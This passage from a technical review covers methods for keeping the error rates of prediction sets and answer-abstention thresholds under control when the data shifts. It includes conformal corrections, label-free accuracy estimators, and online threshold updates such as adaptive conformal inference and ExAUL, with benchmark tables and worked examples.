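Doula tested the method on four datasets. In CIFAR-100-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C, the source is clean photographs and the target is the same photographs with noise, motion blur, or altered brightness or contrast. In SEN12MS, the source is satellite radar and the target is colour images of the same land. In SUN RGB-D, the source is colour photographs of rooms and the target is depth images. The table shows the set coverage and, in brackets, the average number of labels per set, for a coverage target of 90%.

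| Dataset | Possible labels | Calibrated on target labels | Translated, no correction | Translated, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C | 100 | 89% (37.6) | 89% (37.2) | 92% (44.4) |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 200 | 90% (69.7) | 90% (70.2) | 93% (86.3) |
| SEN12MS | 4 | 89% (1.02) | 90% (1.04) | 99% (2.51) |
| SUN RGB-D | 19 | 90% (2.66) | 88% (2.58) | 92% (3.62) |

Most of the improvement came from translation. On three of the datasets, the uncorrected sets did about as well as sets calibrated on target labels. Only SUN RGB-D had a clear shortfall in coverage, which the correction repaired. Reweighting the translated examples nearly repaired it too, with 89.5% coverage and smaller sets.

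The correction was more useful when the translation was poor. The tests covered 328 combinations of dataset, type of shift and translation network, many with networks at an early stage of training. In 11 of these combinations, uncorrected coverage fell more than a percentage point below the result with target labels. Coverage in those 11 averaged 88%, and the correction raised it to about 98%, well above what the user asked for, with sets 1.8 times as large.

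The classifiers in the photograph tests were weak because Doula trained them for only two passes through the data. Even with target labels, the sets on CIFAR-100-C contained, on average, more than a third of the possible labels. A system that must give a single answer would probably have had to abstain on most of these photographs.

### The cost of the correction

With m unlabelled examples on each side and a confidence of 1 − η, the sampling allowance is

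2 √(ln(4/η) / (2m)).

The next table shows how much of a 10% budget is left at 90% confidence if the measured gap is zero.

| Examples on each side | Sampling allowance | Budget left from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.1 points | none |
| 1,000 | 8.6 points | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 5.0 points | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 points | 7.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.9 points | 9.1% |

With 1,000 examples in each sample, the sets must therefore cover 98.6% of the translated examples even if the measured confidence distributions match perfectly. The formula requires a slightly larger margin than necessary because it allows for sampling errors in both directions, although only one matters. A one-sided version would require a margin of 7.7 percentage points instead of 8.6.

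Most of the correction on the photographs was sampling allowance. In a comparison of two confidence measures, Doula reports total corrections of 3.1 points on CIFAR-100-C and 3.5 on Tiny-ImageNet-C. With 10,000 examples on each side, the allowance makes up 2.7 points of each total. The paper's main results give totals of only 1.5 points for the same settings, which can't be right if the allowance follows the formula, because the allowance alone is larger.

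On SEN12MS, the gap was more than 30 points, which exceeded the 10% budget, so the method set its threshold at the lowest probability the model gave to the correct label of any translated example. The sets grew from about one land type to 2.5 out of four, even though the uncorrected sets already had 90% coverage. A likely reason for this unnecessary correction is that the method uses the largest gap anywhere on the confidence scale, while coverage depends only on the scores near the threshold.

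The check can also miss part of a shift. Doula tested the assumption with target labels and found that the confidence gap was up to 4.4 points smaller than the difference in the right labels' probabilities on CIFAR-100-C. An ε of that size would lower the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 85.6%. Coverage was still higher than the result with target labels in 327 of the 328 combinations, which suggests that the method was conservative enough overall to make up for errors in the assumption.

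The same correction would have to be larger for an abstention threshold. This is again a derivation, because Doula tested only prediction sets. Selective risk counts only the answered questions, so even if a similar assumption limited the growth in wrong answers to the confidence gap, the developer would have to divide the correction by the answer rate. At an answer rate of 50%, an allowance of 8.6 points becomes about 17 points of selective risk, which exceeds a 10% risk target.

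### Reading the error rate from confidence scores

Other methods estimate the target error rate directly, without any guarantee. The best known is average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples:

1. Measure the model's error rate on the source.
2. Find the score at which the share of source examples below it equals that error rate. If the model gets 20% of the source wrong, this is the score that separates the lowest 20% from the rest.
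3. Count the share of target examples below the same score. This share is the estimated target error rate.

Some answers below the cutoff are right and some above it are wrong. In the source, these two groups are the same size, so they cancel out in the estimate. The estimate is correct in the target only if the two groups are also the same size there.

The three-band example from the section on harder mixes shows when this happens. The source error rate is 10% and the low band contains 20% of the questions, so the cutoff falls in the middle of that band. The table assumes half of the low band stays below the cutoff in each target.

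| Target | Estimated error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harder mix of scores | 15% | 14.4% |
| More errors at each score | 10% | 20.0% |
| Easier target | 10% | 3.7% |

The estimate is close to the true error rate when only the mix of scores changes. The other two targets have the same score distribution as the source, so the estimate stays at 10%, while the true error rate doubles in one and falls by more than half in the other.

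In Garg and colleagues' own tests, the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. With the model recalibrated on source data and a score based on how evenly the model spread its probability across the classes, the average error was between 0.8 and 7.1 percentage points on a wide range of image and text datasets. These included corrupted photographs, newly collected versions of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, and satellite images from other years and regions.

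The accuracy estimates were further off, by between 7 and 18 points, when the target contained subtypes of the categories that were not in the training data, such as new breeds of dog. Garg and colleagues also analyse a simplified classifier that relies on one dependable cue and one misleading cue. The estimate remains correct if only the misleading cue changes, but the method can overestimate accuracy if the dependable cue becomes weaker in the target.

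### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A larger comparison found that methods that did well on artificial corruptions did not reliably do well on natural changes of domain. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy, which is 1 if a method puts the models in the right order.

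| Target | Rank correlation, average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, artificial corruptions | 0.95 |
| FMoW, satellite images from other years and regions | 0.96 |
| Camelyon17, tissue images from another hospital | 0.30 |
| Waterbirds, water birds shown on land | 0.22 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 |

A method that overstated every model's accuracy by ten points would still rank the models correctly and have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation does not guarantee accurate estimates. But a correlation near zero means the estimates are useless even for choosing the better of two models.

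Some of the failures resemble the insurer example. Jones and colleagues studied a CelebA classifier that relied partly on gender. Classifiers on this dataset tend to label blond men as not blond with high confidence, and Yu and colleagues suggest that such overconfidence explains the poor results on subgroups like this one. Average thresholded confidence counts these confident mistakes as correct answers.

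The direction of an estimator's error matters for abstention, because overstating accuracy can lead a developer to use a threshold that is too permissive. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) compared several estimators, mostly on image datasets. These figures are for models without domain-adversarial training, a technique that teaches a network to ignore differences between domains.

| Method | Average miss | Estimates that did not overstate accuracy |
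|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 points | 29% |
| Disagreement bound | 15.3 points | 99% |
| Disagreement bound, adjusted for overlap | 11.9 points | 93% |

When average thresholded confidence overestimated accuracy, it did so by an average of 8.2 percentage points. If a model's estimated error rate were 10%, overestimating its accuracy by that much would mean its true error rate was about 18%.

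The disagreement bound is more cautious. It uses a second classifier, the critic, which is trained to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. Suppose the model gets 10% of the source wrong, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the source and 20% of the target. The upper limit on the target error rate is then 10 + (20 − 2) = 28%, plus an allowance for sampling error. Mishra and Liu's version gives less weight to disagreement on target examples that resemble the source, which makes the limit tighter but less reliable.

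This bound also assumes that the critic's extra disagreement on the target is at least as large as that of the true labels. This is plausible when the critic is flexible and the true labels follow a similar pattern in both domains. A developer can't check the assumption without target labels, and if the answer key has changed, as it did for the second insurer, the critic has no information about the change.

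Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, later applied average thresholded confidence to nine open language models on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. They set the cutoff on up to four labelled benchmarks and estimated accuracy on the others. The error depended heavily on which score they used. The median error was 8 percentage points with the model's highest uncertainty at any word in its answer, and 20 with the average probability of the words.

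The choice of labelled benchmarks mattered more than the design of the estimator. With one labelled benchmark, learned error predictors, averaged over each benchmark, were off by a median of 20 to 27 points, depending on the language model. With four, the median fell to between 6 and 16 points. Pairing an easy benchmark with a very hard one worked better than using two of medium difficulty. Like the few-shot recalibration of Li and colleagues, this approach gets much of its information from labels in other domains.

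Estimates that are off by a median of 8 points can show that a task is far too hard for a 10% risk target, but they are much too imprecise to confirm that a threshold meets that target.

An accurate estimate of the overall error rate is also weak evidence of how well a threshold would work. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found almost no relation between how accurately their learned predictors estimated a benchmark's error rate and how well those predictors ranked its individual answers. Errors in the scores can cancel out when averaged over hundreds of questions, but a threshold is applied to each score separately.

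## Adjusting the threshold from feedback during use

Once someone checks a few dozen answers, the difference between the two insurers becomes obvious. A developer can therefore start with the source threshold and correct it as people check the system's answers.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for prediction sets, and Kotte applies it to abstention. After each question, the system changes its threshold τ:

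τ_new = τ_old + γ(e − α)

Here e is 1 if the system answered wrongly and 0 if it answered correctly or abstained, and γ is the step size. With a risk target of 10%, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.9γ and anything else lowers it by 0.1γ. The following invented example starts from a source threshold of 0.70 and uses a large step size of 0.1 to make the changes visible.

| Question | Threshold before | Score | Outcome | Threshold after |
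|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | right answer | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | wrong answer | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.75 | abstains | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.90 | right answer | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.80 | wrong answer | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.60 | abstains | 0.84 |

Adding up the steps gives an exact equation:

errors = α × questions + (change in threshold) / γ.

In the table, this gives 0.6 + 0.14/0.1 = 2 errors. If the scores run from 0 to 1, the last term can't grow much beyond 1/γ. With Kotte's usual step of 0.01, that limit is about 100 errors, or one percentage point after 10,000 questions. The equation holds as long as the system never has to stop the threshold at an end of the scale.

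The update rule counts errors as a share of all questions received, including those the system refuses. An abstention lowers the threshold just as a right answer does, so refusing questions allows more mistakes later. If the target error rate is α and the system answers a fraction p of the questions, the selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) tends towards α/p. With a 10% target, a system that answers a fifth of the questions ends up with a selective risk of 50%.

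### Results under drift and after a move

Kotte tested gradual drift by setting thresholds on the first 60% of a dataset and using them on the rest, which in CoNLL-2003, for instance, consists of news articles published later. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations (60%), and adaptive ones in one (4%). In another test, Kotte made the error-prone examples up to three times as common. Violations rose from 8% to 56% with fixed thresholds and stayed below 12% with adaptive ones.

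Kotte gives no answer rates for either test, so the adaptive thresholds may have met the target mainly by refusing more questions. The drift test results also come from what Kotte calls the original run, which may have used an earlier version of the code that chose thresholds without stopping at the first failure. If so, the fixed thresholds may have been too permissive from the start.

On the 16 moves to harder datasets, the adaptive thresholds did no better than the fixed ones. The selective risk exceeded the 10% target in 14 of the 16 runs at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. At a step of 0.01, the other two runs used Qwen2.5-72B, which answered almost nothing.

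The threshold update in these runs probably had the wrong sign. Kotte's system answers when the score reaches the threshold, but the printed formula has α − e where it should have e − α, so an error lowers the threshold and lets more answers through. The results fit this mistake. Qwen2.5-14B answered 92% of the Natural Questions and got 73% of those answers wrong, which is 67 errors per 100 questions. With the correct sign, the formula would have limited it to about 13 errors per 100 questions. Qwen2.5-72B refused nearly all 1,287 questions from WNUT-17, although under the corrected rule 1,000 abstentions in a row should have lowered its threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom.

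Correcting the sign would prevent many errors but probably few of the violations. Every model got at least 40% of the target questions wrong, so each would have to abstain on some questions to reduce its errors to 10 per 100 questions. The selective risk, which is the error rate among answered questions only, would then settle above 10%.

### Leaving the threshold alone after an abstention

The system can control selective risk by updating the threshold only when it answers. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) proposes updates of this kind. In its two-class example, the ordinary method had an acceptable error rate over all cases but far too many errors among the selected ones. Updating only on the selected cases brought their error rate close to the target.

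For an abstention threshold, the equation then becomes

errors = α × answers + (change in threshold) / γ.

Because the threshold rises only after a wrong answer, it can never be more than one step above the highest possible score. If it starts at 0.70 with a step of 0.01, the number of errors never exceeds 10% of the number of answers by more than 31, whatever questions arrive.

However, if a run of hard questions pushes the threshold above every score, the system stops answering, gets no more feedback and never recovers. A compromise is to lower the threshold slightly after each abstention, by βγ with β smaller than α. This allows at most β additional errors per abstention. With β at 1% and half of the questions answered, the long-run selective risk is at most 11%. Kotte did not test this variant.

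### A monitor that sees every right answer

Kotte's alternative is a monitor that learns the right answer to every question, including those it refused:

1. For each candidate threshold, record the error rate on all past questions whose scores reached it.
2. Add a margin that makes this an upper bound at all times at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For the next question, use the lowest threshold with a bound of at most α. If there is none, abstain.

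On the 16 moves, the monitor had no violations because it answered almost nothing. It answered far more on easier streams or with a looser target.

| Stream | Model | Risk target | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction | Qwen2.5-14B | 10% | 65% | 0% |
| CoNLL-2003 | Qwen2.5-14B | 40% | 97% | 26% |
| CoNLL-2003 | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 96% | 24% |
| From CoNLL-2003 to WNUT-17 | Ministral-8B | 40% | 56% | within target |

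The monitor refused 212 of the 600 JSON documents, although the model made almost no mistakes. By Kotte's formula, a single threshold needs exactly 212 error-free examples at a δ of 10%. The Clopper–Pearson bound needs 22, but it is valid for only one check. Kotte's proof also divides δ among the candidate thresholds, which would raise the number to about 510 for a grid of 200. This run therefore probably used the undivided δ.

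Averaging over the whole history also makes the monitor slow to detect a sudden change. Suppose 2% of the first 5,000 answers above a threshold were wrong, and the error rate then jumps to 30%. The monitor would keep using that threshold for about 1,400 more questions, and the model would answer about 420 of them wrongly.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Companies rarely find out the right answer to a question their system refused. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, assume only that users rate each answer they see as right or wrong. Their method, ExAUL, does not need a source threshold. It gives equal weight to 1,000 thresholds between 0 and 1, then repeats these steps for each question:

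1. Draw a threshold at random, in proportion to the weights.
2. Show the answer if its score reaches this threshold, and collect the rating.
3. Set a charge of 0 for a right answer, about α for an abstention and about 1 for a wrong answer.
4. Apply the charge to every threshold that would have led to the same decision.
5. Divide the charge by the total probability of those thresholds, plus a small constant, and reduce their weights accordingly.

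In step 4, one rating can give information about many thresholds. If a wrong answer had a score of 0.7, the system would have shown it at every threshold up to 0.7, so all of those thresholds lose weight. After an abstention, the system learns nothing about the lower thresholds at which it would have shown the answer. The division in step 5 compensates for decisions that the system rarely makes.

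Here is an invented example with four thresholds, a 10% risk target and much larger weight changes than ExAUL would make.

| Event | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong answer with a score of 0.7 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Abstention at a score of 0.5 | 21% | 21% | 20% | 38% |

The error moves weight to the strictest threshold, and the abstention moves a little of it back.

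### Streams of trivia, search and medical questions

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL on streams of 30,000 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from Natural Questions, with a risk target of 10%. The latest version of their paper uses GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each stream switched datasets once, alternated between them in blocks of 3,000 questions, or changed gradually. They report that ExAUL kept the selective risk under control when the questions changed from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, while the risk of a version without step 4 rose sharply just after an abrupt switch.

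They also moved between these datasets and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The target selective risk was 10% for the streams with Natural Questions and 5% for those with TriviaQA. The risk stayed close to the target in both directions, and the system abstained more after moving to medical questions. They show the answer rates for all these streams only in plots.

All these results are averages over the whole stream, so easy questions can offset hard ones. Lee and colleagues show this in streams of 60,000 questions, with different shares taken from Natural Questions. The table gives the selective risk at a 10% target.

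| Stream and model | 20% Natural Questions | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed throughout, GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Mixed throughout, Llama | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| TriviaQA first, GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| TriviaQA first, Llama | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

Within these streams, the risk was about 5% to 7% on TriviaQA and 16% to 21% on Natural Questions. Users who arrive after a switch to Natural Questions can therefore see errors at about twice the target rate while the overall average looks fine.

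For GPT-5.4, more feedback would not solve this. The confidence score measures agreement among sampled answers, and 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers to Natural Questions had the highest possible score. No threshold can separate the 14.8% of these that were wrong from those that were right. In a stream of 3 million questions that began with Natural Questions, ExAUL moved towards abstaining on everything, but the risk among the few answers it had given stayed above the target throughout the first half.

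The ratings in these tests were also better than a company could expect from real users. GPT-5.4-nano produced them by comparing each answer with a reference answer, and agreed with human annotators about 92% of the time. Real users often ask because they don't know the answer, and many never leave a rating. To test the effect of wrong ratings, Lee and colleagues flipped 20% of the ratings at random on Natural Questions. With a 20% target, GPT-5.4's selective risk rose from 18.1% to 22.9%, while Llama's hardly changed.

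### What the guarantees allow

ExAUL's guarantee applies at the end of a stream of T questions, with T fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of errors exceeds α times the number of answers by at most an amount that grows with √T. For 30,000 questions, 1,000 thresholds and a δ of 10%, the bound is about 2,100 excess errors at an answer rate of 50%. With a 10% target, the selective risk could therefore reach 24%. Reducing the possible excess to one percentage point would take about 6 million questions. The measured results were much better than this worst case.

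Kotte proves that a system that gets feedback only on its answers can't keep its selective risk within the target at all times under arbitrary shift. In the proof, an opponent makes the first answer wrong, which immediately puts the selective risk at 100%. To guarantee that its risk stays within the target, the system would have to answer nothing, except with probability δ.

This is consistent with ExAUL's guarantee, which allows some excess errors and applies only at the end. One wrong answer uses up 0.9 of the 2,100 excess errors allowed. If the system then abstained on everything else, its final selective risk would still be 100%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on selective risk is uninformative when the system hardly ever answers.

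Kotte attributes the problem to limited feedback, but the proof applies equally to full feedback, because any system has to decide whether to answer before it knows if the answer is right. An opponent could show the monitor 212 right answers and then make the next one, the first that users see, wrong. The monitor's theorem would still hold because it bounds the average expected error over all past questions above a threshold, and users may never have seen answers to most of those questions. Full feedback still helps because the monitor can gather evidence before it answers anything and can start answering again when the questions become easier.

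| Method | Feedback needed | What it limits | When the limit holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | Ratings of given answers | Errors per question received | On average in the long run |
| Updates after answers only | Ratings of given answers | Errors per answer, plus a fixed allowance | At all times, but the system may stop answering |
| ExAUL | Ratings of given answers | Errors per answer, plus an allowance that grows with √T | After T questions, with probability 1 − δ |
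| Full-feedback monitor | Right answers to all questions | Average expected error on past questions above a threshold | At all times, with probability 1 − δ |

### Labels used and errors seen

Each rating is a label, so if ExAUL answers half of a 30,000-question stream, it uses 15,000 labels, and the monitor uses 30,000. By comparison, Llama needed about 250 labels for most of the possible gain in its answer rate on ARC-Challenge. Continuous feedback makes more sense when the questions keep changing, or when the work already produces ratings, for example when staff review every extracted form.

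The equations for adaptive updates also show how many errors users see before the threshold settles. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 in the source domain and needs to be 0.90 in the target domain. Whatever order the questions come in, the system makes 0.20/γ more errors than the target error rate allows while the threshold rises. That is 20 excess errors with a step size γ of 0.01 and 200 with a step size of 0.001. A step size of 0.1 reduces the excess to two, but each later error then moves the threshold by 0.09, so it keeps fluctuating.

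ExAUL starts out more permissive because it has no source threshold to rely on. At first, it shows about 30% of the answers that score 0.3. With the settings for 30,000 questions, it takes roughly 40 wrong answers scoring around 0.9 to halve the weight of the thresholds below 0.9 relative to those above, even ignoring the abstentions that pull the other way. In a simulated conversation about Wikipedia passages with a 10% target, the selective risk over the first 15,000 questions was still about 11%, compared with 19% without abstention. Giving more initial weight to thresholds near the source threshold might shorten this phase, but Lee and colleagues always start with equal weights.

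A developer can spare users these early errors by having staff check the first few hundred answers before anyone else sees them. The monitor did much the same with its first 212 JSON documents.
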